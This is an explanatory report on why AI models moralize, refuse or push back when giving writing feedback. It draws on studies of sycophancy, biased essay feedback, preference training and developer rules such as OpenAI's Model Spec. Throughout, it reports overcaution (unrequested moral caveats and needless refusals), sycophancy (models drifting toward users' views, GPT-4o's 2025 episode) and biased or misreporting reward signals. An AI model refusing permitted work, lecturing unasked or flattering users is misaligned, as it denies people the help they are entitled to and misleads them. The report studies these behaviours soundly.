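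Before reading any arguments, the models often had firm positions. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 percent of the answers took the same side. But every model changed its position on many issues once it read some arguments, so these initial answers, which are essentially questionnaire results, may predict little about a conversation. Grok 3 was the most easily moved, with a score 39 percent above the median. In earlier research, Röttger and colleagues also noted that the positions models choose in multiple-choice tests often differ from those they express in open-ended writing.

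A few arguments backfired. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only arguments against banning TikTok, its support for a ban rose by 12.2 percent. For each model that completed the full test, there were also some issues on which one-sided arguments had no effect. A writer whose column is about one of those issues may get an assistant that disagrees however good the column is.

Arguments had an especially large effect on refusals. Without them, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83 percent of the time, on sanctuary cities 69 percent and on legal abortion 38 percent. Adding any arguments, even balanced ones, lowered these rates drastically. If the same holds for feedback, columnists will be refused less often than the rates for bare political questions suggest, because a pasted column is full of arguments. But a column can also contain wording that triggers a refusal, as Ann Coulter's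 experience with Gemini shows.

Triedman and Shmatikov kept the user's opinion out of the question to isolate the effect of the arguments, but real requests for feedback combine the two. Their paper cites earlier work on sycophancy in which hints of the user's opinion strongly biased answers towards it, including in a writing-feedback task. Most writers who submit a one-sided draft should therefore expect more agreement than pushback, though some models and subjects are exceptions.

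### The same essay from a different student

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested AI feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. The researchers told four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) to act as an English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. They kept each essay the same and added one sentence about its author, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."

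Some words appeared significantly more often in feedback for one kind of student than for another. Feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian students contained more words such as "responsibility" and "diverse", and fewer such as "claim" and "evidence", than feedback for white students. The words "empathy", "respectful" and "mindful" appeared more often in feedback for girls than for boys. Feedback for students described as English language learners concentrated on spelling and grammar and dealt less with their arguments.

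Some of the comments moralize. GPT-4o told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". The correction was right, but appealing to self-respect made a typing error a matter of character. GPT-3.5 advised a girl to write about how community service could benefit "girls like us" and foster empathy, though the essay could make its case without either point.

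For each description of a student, the researchers calculated what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of feedback for that description. Calling the student Black raised that share from 1.0 to 2.9 percent. Calling the student an English language learner raised it from 4.9 to 8.7 percent, and calling the student female raised it only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. Calling the student White also slightly increased the share of words typical of feedback for Black students, so mentioning race at all seems to prompt some comments about identity.

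The most common fault was leniency. Tan and colleagues conclude that several groups, including Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students, got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. Human teachers have done the same with minority students, partly for fear of appearing racist. A student who is told "Your personal story is powerful!" instead of that evidence is missing may learn less from the feedback, though they may enjoy it more.

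Word counts don't measure the quality of the feedback, and the models are old. The request also invited some adaptation by telling the models to address the student's needs and then giving one fact about the student. For racial and gender labels, only 24 to 38 percent of the most typical words were the same for both assignments, so the community service topic may explain some of the talk of responsibility.

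The effects were much weaker when the only cue was a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. Names associated with Black Americans still made the words typical of feedback for Black students somewhat more common, but the results were inconsistent. A byline is therefore likely to matter less than an explicit description in the prompt or a saved profile. A writer who suspects that a profile is shaping the feedback can submit the same draft several times with the assistant's memory on and several times with it off.

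## Why does training produce moralizing?

No published experiment appears to have identified which stage of training causes AI models to moralize in writing feedback. Researchers have done so for related behaviors, such as a political lean, a preference for vague answers and a tendency to answer moral questions with "no". Most explanations of moralizing therefore combine a result from another task with a guess about how it applies to feedback on drafts.

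### Before and after chatbot training

A model presumably learns the language of moral disapproval from the sermons, editorials and advice columns in its pretraining text. Pretraining is less likely to also create the habit of using that language unasked. The most relevant experiment, from University College London, was about moral dilemmas rather than users' drafts.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. On dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this bias towards "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according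 to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Something in the chatbot training therefore seems to have caused the biases. The comparison can't identify the cause more precisely because that training has several stages, and the results cover only one family of models.

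Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) objected in *OMIT the Action* that the London study had used only 13 dilemmas with paired wordings, and built a set of 218. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell them to. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" shows a bias toward inaction, whatever happens to the deer. Eight models did this in 6 to 55 percent of the scenarios. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49 percent in the small version to 11 percent in the large one. The researchers had selected dilemmas likely to expose the bias, so these rates are higher than they would be for a random set.

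The lean towards "no" may come from the answer format rather than a moral judgment. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and found that the largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and the order of the options. Several of the newest models looked consistent when Huang reversed the question, but other tests showed a bias towards one verdict.

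A chatbot biased towards answering "no" might say it both when a writer asks "Is this insult acceptable?" and when they ask "Should I cut this insult?" A bias towards inaction would instead mostly favour leaving a draft alone. The London study is good evidence that chatbot training can create moral habits nobody intended, but it didn't test for lecturing.

### Example answers that contain lectures

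After pretraining, developers train the model on example answers written to guidelines, and some guidelines have asked for moral comment. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe an early method from Anthropic in which a model wrote many of the examples itself:

1. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
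2. They asked the model to criticise its own answer according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random.
3. They asked it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, and repeated the criticism and rewriting until they had four revisions.
4. They trained a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with answers to ordinary requests.

Under some of the principles, the model was supposed to comment on the user as well as the answer. For example, it was supposed to "politely point out any harmful assumptions from the human".

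Repeated critique and revision could also make answers preachier. In one published example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. The model's first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks, and the model calls it perfect in the next critique. But the procedure requires more rounds, and in a later critique the model asks for stronger discouragement. The third revision ends with "Please do not commit a crime." Bai and colleagues noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

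These documented training examples contain moral pushback, which models learn to imitate. Models may carry the habit over from requests for help with shoplifting to feedback on a columnist's draft, but that is an inference. Training examples can also reduce moralizing, for instance when contractors rewrite preachy answers as plain ones.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Preference training can make a habit far more common than the raters' choices would suggest. Raters choose between two answers, A and B, and a reward model learns scores, rA and rB, that predict their choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula:

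P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. Solving it for the gap between the scores gives rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Developers then adjust the model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, each answer's new probability follows a standard result:

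new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

Suppose two pieces of feedback on the rent control op-ed are identical, except that one ends with a moral caveat about tenants. Raters prefer the one with the caveat 60 percent of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the odds of a caveat rise by a factor of exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the original model added the caveat 10 percent of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 58:9, a probability of about 86 percent.

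The table shows how often the trained model would add the caveat for other values, always starting from 10 percent:

| Raters who prefer the caveat | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 53% | 11% | 12% | 27% |
| 60% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

With a weak penalty, even a 53 to 47 split among raters in favor of the caveat nearly triples how often the model adds it. If 60 percent of raters favor the caveat, nearly all users would get it, even though four raters in ten disliked it.

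The formula also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 raters find the caveat a slight improvement and gain 1 point each, while 40 find it insufferable and lose 5 points each. The caveat makes the group worse off by an average of 1.4 points per person but still gets the higher reward.

Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and no reward model isolates a caveat this neatly. The calculation shows that preference training can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit, but not that this happened with moral caveats. In a formal analysis cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Shapira and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that training against a learned reward can amplify biases in the raters' choices.

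Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for distorted preferences in reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier with jargon, while changing as little else as possible. People, four reward models and three general-purpose models then judged 100 pairs of answers for each trait. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, and the reward models' choices did so more than 50 percent of the time on jargon and vagueness.

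The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model can learn from even this slight preference. On the rewritten pairs, the five traits had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clearly positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

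Moralizing is not one of the five traits, though vagueness comes close. "Housing is a complex issue that affects many people" is a typical caveat, and it is vague. Raters may penalise vagueness less because vague statements are hard to prove wrong. A reward model that favours length and vagueness would plausibly favour that sentence, whatever its moral content. Training the reward models on extra pairs in which the padded answer loses reduced the conflict with human judgment from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. A developer could try the same with pairs in which the answers differ only in that the losing one includes a lecture.

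### Do reward models have politics?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

The researchers then trained 12 reward models of their own to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the little political content they found in the data. Eleven of the 12 still favoured left-leaning statements. The cause remains unexplained. False statements and right-leaning ones may share a stylistic quirk, such as more negations, but a simple model based only on short word sequences reproduced the pattern on just one of the four datasets.

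The lean also depended on the topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, and the right on taxes. These preferences could therefore push feedback on an op-ed about a carbon tax in both directions.

These results come from experiments, but their link to pushback is an inference, because the reward models scored isolated statements written by GPT-3.5, not edits of someone's column. Fulay and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models moved left after fine-tuning, which fits the idea that rewards are partly responsible. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) lists many other studies that found a left lean, but those mostly tested the answers of finished models, so they don't confirm that the lean comes from reward models. The finding about reward models still needs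 to be replicated on current ones.

Preference training can also reward agreement with the user, as Sharma and colleagues argued in their work on sycophancy. This may be why most of the models Fu and colleagues tested moved towards the user's politics instead of arguing.

### From dangerous requests to sensitive ones

Safety training often applies the same methods to dangerous requests, and the results depend heavily on what developers tell the raters. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless of two answers. A refusal is about as harmless as an answer gets, so the workers rewarded refusals. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it replied that it was "unable to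 provide responses to this".

Unsolicited moralizing is well documented, but the usual explanation for it is an inference. If most training requests that mention sex, race or religion are attempts to provoke an ugly response, a model can score well by reacting to the topic instead of the harm. Gemini's refusal to punctuate Coulter's column would fit this explanation.

Constitutional AI was designed to replace unexplained refusals with explained objections. In its second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using another set of 16 principles, and its choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness. The new assistant was "virtually never evasive", but it could lecture at length. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it reasonably objected to the stereotype. It then told the user to learn about the harms of racism to become "an equal opportunity employer", although the user hadn't mentioned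 hiring, and suggested therapy for anyone struggling with these issues.

Bai and colleagues were aware of the problem and report that overtrained models could be "overly harsh" or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Three of the 16 principles were warnings against preachy, accusatory or condescending answers. But each comparison used one principle at random, so about four in five had no such warning. Another principle was to prefer the answer that sounded more like Martin Luther King or Gandhi. Rewording the principles seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading the answers rather than measuring the effect.

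They also limited how strongly the judging model could prefer one answer. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of its choice. A preference of 99 percent implies a reward gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. The researchers restricted these preferences to between 40 and 60 percent, which limits the gap for each comparison to 0.405, the gap in the invented example. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. This is the paper's most direct evidence that overconfident judgments in training can make an assistant harsher, although it too is qualitative.

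### A system prompt can do it without training

A system prompt can cause political or moral commentary without any change to the model, as Grok's remarks on South Africa showed. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much everyday moralizing comes from system prompts, because many companies keep theirs private.

Instructions meant to prevent flattery could easily lead a model to moralize. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests a prompt that instructs the model to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate" and to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence. That suits a research assistant, but it would probably make a proofreading tool dispute a writer's claim that builders stop building.

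### If users dislike lectures, why does training keep them?

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts, suggest that users strongly dislike refusals on moral grounds but hardly mark answers down for moral caveats. This may help explain why training on human preferences would produce moralizing that people complain about.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons. An ethical refusal declines the request on moral, legal or safety grounds. An ethical disclaimer raises such a concern but attempts the task anyway, for example by saying that the model does not promote gambling and then providing a betting formula. Technical refusals and disclaimers cite the model's limitations, such as a lack of current data. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content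 Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The table shows how often each type of answer won:

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 43% | 44% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |

The AI judges declared fewer ties than users did, which raises most of their percentages. Among users, ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones, and they beat an ordinary answer only 4 percent of the time. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive. But many refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, such as dark humour or questions about cheating in video games.

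Ethical disclaimers resemble moralizing in writing feedback more closely than refusals do. Users voted for answers with disclaimers about as often as for ordinary answers. But longer answers tend to win, and once Pasch accounted for length and similarity to the prompt, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points. Users may therefore dislike the disclaimer but like the longer answer that comes with it. Training a reward model on the raw votes would give it little basis for penalising disclaimers.

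The result for disclaimers is less certain than the one for refusals. Only 1.2 percent of answers contained an ethical disclaimer, and Pasch had only about 100 hand-labelled examples for training and testing the classifier on disclaimers. Chatbot Arena users are also often there to test models, and someone comparing two chatbots for fun may not mind a caveat that would annoy a columnist on deadline.

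Studies of refusals suggest that people mind losing help more than hearing a reason. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A developer could reasonably conclude that helping while adding a moral explanation is a good compromise, but it's a poor one for a writer whose request needed no refusal.

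Raters and users may also want different things. A crowdworker usually judges answers to someone else's request, often under instructions about harm, and doesn't have to read the same moralizing paragraph on every draft. This difference is plausible, but Pasch compared users only with AI judges. After adjusting for length and similarity to the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users but only 12 with GPT-4o. Technical refusals lowered it by about 20 points with both, so GPT-4o was more lenient than users only when the reason for refusing was moral.

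Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which models trained to refuse then reward other models for refusing. The results support a weaker version of this concern. When GPT-4o was the judge, ethical refusals lost 50 percent of the time and won 31 percent, so training on its average verdict would still make refusals rarer, though less strongly than training on users' votes would. The loop could still operate on particular subjects where the judge prefers a refusal. Pasch did not observe any training, so the loop remains a hypothesis.

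### Does training against flattery cause more pushback?

Training an assistant not to flatter could make it needlessly argumentative, as Anthropic suggested may have happened with Claude Sonnet 5. Research from 2026 found a related side effect, though in question answering rather than writing feedback.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares how models respond to unsupported pressure from a user and to real evidence. A good model should resist the pressure but change its answer in response to the evidence. The methods tested often improved one behaviour but worsened the other, even when the researchers trained for both. The two behaviours also relied on some of the same components inside the models, which may be why they are hard to separate. When giving feedback on writing, an assistant that resists evidence as well as pressure might question a correct figure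 and keep objecting after the writer supplied the source.

The trade-off may partly depend on how much room a model has to reason. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when the model could not finish its reasoning. When it had enough room to finish, the two could be separated, and self-correction became the larger effect. A model limited to short replies by a tool might therefore be less likely to correct itself than the same model in an ordinary chat.

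Both studies concern what a model does after a user disagrees with it. Neither measured whether training against flattery makes a model volunteer moral objections to a draft. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with data that discourages flattery and one without, and asking both to proofread the same opinion columns.

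## What have developers told their assistants to do, and has it worked?

Training can make an assistant preachy by accident, and several developers have responded with written rules against it. OpenAI's published rules are especially detailed and include one about changing a user's text. Most of the evidence on whether models follow such rules comes from questions and requests for new text, not from feedback on drafts.

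### What OpenAI allows in an edit

OpenAI ranks the rules in its *Model Spec* by authority. In the version of 27 October 2025, nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two levels. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override all the rules below those levels, and users can override most of them. Guidelines are the weakest rules because context alone can cancel them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the guideline against swearing.

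"Avoid overstepping" is a user-level rule, so it applies until a user or a company explicitly changes it. It covers requests to transform a text, such as by translating it, annotating it or changing its format. The assistant must not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat, it may say that the text needs other changes. If another program will use the output, the assistant should do the task without comment.

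The assistant may still make a change that the task requires. In OpenAI's example of adding type labels to buggy code, it leaves the bug alone but changes a 0 to 0.0, because the labels would otherwise be wrong. In a chat, it also reports that change.

Under this rule, ChatGPT could proofread the rent control op-ed and query the 50 percent figure in a note below the text. A proofreading tool that pastes the model's output straight into a document would have no place for that note, so the writer's wording would be protected but they would miss a useful warning. The tool's developer could fix this by giving the model a separate field for queries.

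The rule works best for narrow requests such as "Fix the commas", which allows changes only to commas. "Edit and improve this essay", roughly what the Mind Matters author typed in 2023, sets no limit, so it's unclear whether deleting a whole experiment would break the rule. One of OpenAI's examples for voice conversations helps a little. When a user hearing about Mount Everest asks the assistant to continue in a Nepalese accent, only the accent should change, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant also starts talking about "brave sherpas". By the same reasoning, an assistant asked to shorten a paragraph shouldn't also soften its claim.

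OpenAI also allows the assistant, in specific cases, to transform restricted material that a user supplies, even though it may not write such material from scratch. Sexual content involving minors is the only category it must never produce, even by transforming a user's text.

OpenAI's policy sets a separate limit on political writing that users can't override. The assistant must not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but should decline to write posts that use economic anxiety to turn 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain against the government. A newspaper column is allowed because it addresses a general audience. The assistant might refuse to help a campaign worker with a letter aimed at young voters, and it would be following the policy if it did.

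### A moral caveat about Stalin

"Don't have an agenda" forbids the assistant from ever steering users towards aims of its own. OpenAI's examples of steering include concealing relevant facts, emphasising or omitting certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. An assistant that cut the best argument from a column to weaken the column would break this rule. "Avoid overstepping" applies instead if the assistant cut the argument because it tends towards smooth, general prose, which the editing experiments suggest is the more common reason.

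"Assume an objective point of view" mainly covers answering questions. The assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position, giving each space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI rejects an answer about dog adoption as having an "overly moralistic tone" because it argues only for shelters and ignores valid reasons for choosing a breeder. It also rejects an answer to "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?" that recommends using the holiday to support "causes that promote equity", and accepts one that begins with "Absolutely!"

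Under a related rule, the assistant should present views from anywhere on the spectrum when a user asks, which allows one-sided writing such as op-eds. The table summarises some of OpenAI's examples of good and bad responses.

| Request | Acceptable response | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A business plan for a tobacco company | Writes the plan, noting heavy regulation and competition | Raises ethical questions before the plan |
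| An argument for limiting buildings to three storeys | Writes the argument | Refuses, objecting that limits may harm cities |
| A critique of OpenAI for not open-sourcing its models | Writes the critique | Refuses to criticise its maker |
| An argument that Stalin was a good leader | Adds a moral caveat, then makes the argument | Refuses because of the deaths Stalin caused |
| Racist jokes | Declines briefly and offers other jokes | Declines and urges the user to be kind |

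The acceptable response about Stalin opens with the caveat that his regime killed millions. It then offers aspects of his leadership that people could see as effective, "though not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense". The user had not asked for the caveat or the weaker claim. A student assigned to defend Stalin in a debate would have to delete the caveat and strengthen the claim.

People usually defend unrequested counterarguments on the grounds that readers never see the prompt. That defence applies to this caveat too, and a sentence at the top is easy to remove. But tobacco also kills millions of people, and OpenAI rejects an ethical preamble there. The difference may be that OpenAI wants its models to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery are wrong. However, it applies that exception to questions and doesn't explain when a caveat belongs in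 a persuasive text. If the student had written the essay and asked for a proofread, a model following "Avoid overstepping" would leave the thesis alone.

Context can also make an unrequested comment acceptable. In another example, a user who has said they live in the US asks whether Black lives matter, and then whether all lives matter. The assistant answers yes both times and adds that people who rejected the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase "all lives matter." A Korean user who asks whether all lives matter, with no prior context, just gets a yes. OpenAI considers the extra sentence relevant information for the American user, though that user may well hear it as a reproach.

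A company can order ideological pushback. OpenAI lets companies instruct its model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and concedes that users may not know about the instruction. It says third parties must not introduce biases into ChatGPT that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, but that protection doesn't cover writers who use another company's editing tool.

### From "don't persuade" to "don't persuade unasked"

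The first *Model Spec*, from May 2024, had a broader ban on persuasion. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, lists ten default behaviours, including "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this default would stop an assistant from helping a user who wanted to hear the case against their own view.

OpenAI made a major revision to its Model Spec in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company said it wanted people to be able to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include three that were not among the ten defaults of 2024: presenting any point on an opinion spectrum, treating no topic as off limits, and avoiding sycophancy.

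By October 2025, whether OpenAI's assistant could try to persuade a user depended on the user's request. OpenAI now counts it as a failure if the assistant declines to argue with someone who types "Change my mind". But when a user insists that the Earth is flat and shows no interest in the evidence, the assistant should state the scientific consensus without arguing further.

Another of the 2024 defaults was to "encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", which an assistant could easily take as permission to lecture. In the October 2025 version, the assistant still assumes that people have a weak preference for kindness, but this must never override their instructions. For the request for racist jokes, OpenAI also labels the refusal that urges kindness as "definitely judgmental and preachy".

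OpenAI also changed its advice on refusals. In April 2025, it wanted most refusals to be a single sentence with a brief apology. In September, it switched to what it calls safe completion, where the assistant briefly explains why it can't fully comply and then helps as far as it can. Both versions forbid preachiness. The newer approach is more useful to someone whose request is partly acceptable, but requiring an explanation also gives the model more opportunity to lecture.

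OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions. The first, in December 2025, added principles for users under 18. The second, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", which could affect how readily they question a wrong figure in a draft. The notes don't include the new wording.

### Constitutions and system prompts

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists several overcautious behaviours, including unrequested moralizing, needless caveats, refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence, and refusing to engage with fiction or hypothetical questions. Several of these match the documented complaints, and the last could apply to the blogger whose sword scene Claude declined to write.

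OpenAI relies more on pairs of good and bad answers, while Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and leaves the decision to Claude. Explanations may work better in situations nobody foresaw, such as a satirical column that insults several groups at once. The pairs make it easier for an outsider to show that a model has broken a rule.

Developers have also put rules against lecturing into system prompts. In the prompt it suggested for Llama 4 in 2025, Meta told the model never to "lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive" and banned phrases that imply moral superiority, including "it's important to" and "Remember". A list of phrases is easy to check but crude. It rules out ordinary editorial advice such as "It's important to cite a source for this figure" and misses reproaches such as "Tenants deserve better than this column".

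In its published system prompt for Claude 4, also from 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to explain why it was declining a request, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". OpenAI's safe completions, by contrast, include an explanation. Anthropic's instruction prevents lectures, but a writer whose paragraph Claude declines to edit can't tell whether the problem is one word or the whole argument. The experiments on refusals also found that people were more satisfied when the assistant gave a reason. One neutral sentence identifying the problem would probably serve writers better than no explanation or a paragraph of justification.

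xAI has published system prompts for Grok that forbid lecturing too. Such instructions are cheap and quick to change, but they may not reach every user. Another company can run Llama 4 without Meta's suggested prompt, and a business that reaches Claude or Grok through its own software normally writes its own instructions. A habit that developers suppress only through a system prompt can therefore return in somebody else's editing tool.

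### The federal order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

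One complaint in the order is that a model told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI includes nearly the same question as an example in its *Model Spec* and labels as correct the answer that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay.

The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025. It relies largely on vendors disclosing documents such as acceptable use policies and model cards, and on giving users a way to report bad outputs. The rules apply to government purchases, not to the assistants that columnists and students use, though a developer might prefer to train one model for both markets.

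The exception for judgments that users ask for makes sense for writing, since a speechwriter needs one-sided text. But the neutrality principle addresses intentional bias, while the editing experiments mostly point to unintended habits. A model could soften every argument it edits without anyone having built in a partisan judgment.

### Contractors who rewrite preachy answers

Developers have also tried to remove moralizing through training. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors on projects for Google and Meta were flagging and rewriting preachy answers. Developers can train a model on the rewritten answers, and can use the pairs of original and rewritten answers to train a reward model.

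The method should work best on added commentary, because a contractor can see the moralizing sentence and delete it. It is less suited to silent edits, such as Gemini's change to Ann Coulter's joke about California, because they add no commentary to flag. Coulter complained after the reported projects, but that doesn't show they failed, since they may not have covered editing.

Contractors also have to agree on what counts as preachy, and even trained annotators sometimes disagree. A project that rewards people for finding preachiness may also teach a model to avoid useful warnings. One safeguard would be to include answers with a legitimate correction, such as a query about the 50 percent figure, and check that contractors leave it in.

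### Do models follow their developers' rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. The researchers split three documents into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 invent situations to test each one. For the rule about being "rationally optimistic", one situation involved a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The researchers selected 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each response followed the rule.

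Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64 percent of the time. Their paper gives GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's rules as 74 percent in the results but 79 percent in the introduction. They chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these figures don't measure how often the models follow the rules in ordinary conversations.

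The ranking of the three developers means less than it seems to, because the rules differed. Anthropic's rules came from its 2023 constitution, not the 2026 version. Google's came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. OpenAI's came from the April 2025 *Model Spec*, the most recent and detailed of the three.

Two of the results for individual rules are relevant to moralizing:

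- **Judgmental refusals.** Most models did poorly on OpenAI's rule that refusals should be short and never preachy. The GPT models were the exception. Claude models did better than OpenAI's own on the *Model Spec* as a whole, but many of their refusals were long and included commentary that readers could find judgmental.
- **Varied political opinions.** OpenAI's models also tended to do better at presenting different political views. However, GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. A model that readily writes for any side may also be readier to write propaganda aimed at a particular group.

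These results suggest that OpenAI's rules, or the training behind them, had some effect on its own models. But the refusal rule also required brevity, so a courteous refusal could fail for being three sentences long. Claude was following a different developer's instructions and had not been told to keep refusals to one sentence.

Scores for single rules are also imprecise. A model that follows a rule in 16 of 20 prompts scores 80 percent, but its true rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Using three judges doesn't narrow that range, because it doesn't add prompts. Among the judges, Gemini was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh.

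A low score can also come from a badly worded rule. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm required the assistant to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice, so the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues considered these scores misleadingly low, since CPR instructions could save someone's life.

Newer models did not reliably follow their developers' rules better than older ones. GPT-4o followed OpenAI's rules better than GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Anthropic's better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All 16 models tested are now old, and the test used single prompts. Although OpenAI's rules include "Avoid overstepping", the paper doesn't report how often models made unrequested changes to a writer's draft.

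Ahmed and colleagues also describe a case in which training overrode a written rule. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the *Model Spec* explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI said the changes behind the problem included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rule against moralizing could fail in the same way if raters kept rewarding answers with moral caveats.

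### What GPT-5.3 Instant changed

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, partly because users had complained that its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be overcautious or preachy. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and tones down "overly defensive or moralizing preambles".

OpenAI supported this claim with one pair of answers. A user had asked for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant began with "Yes" but would not help the user hit a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. It offered fictional numbers, a physics lesson or a game simulation, and asked whether the question was about real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight, the distance and the wind, and worked through an example.

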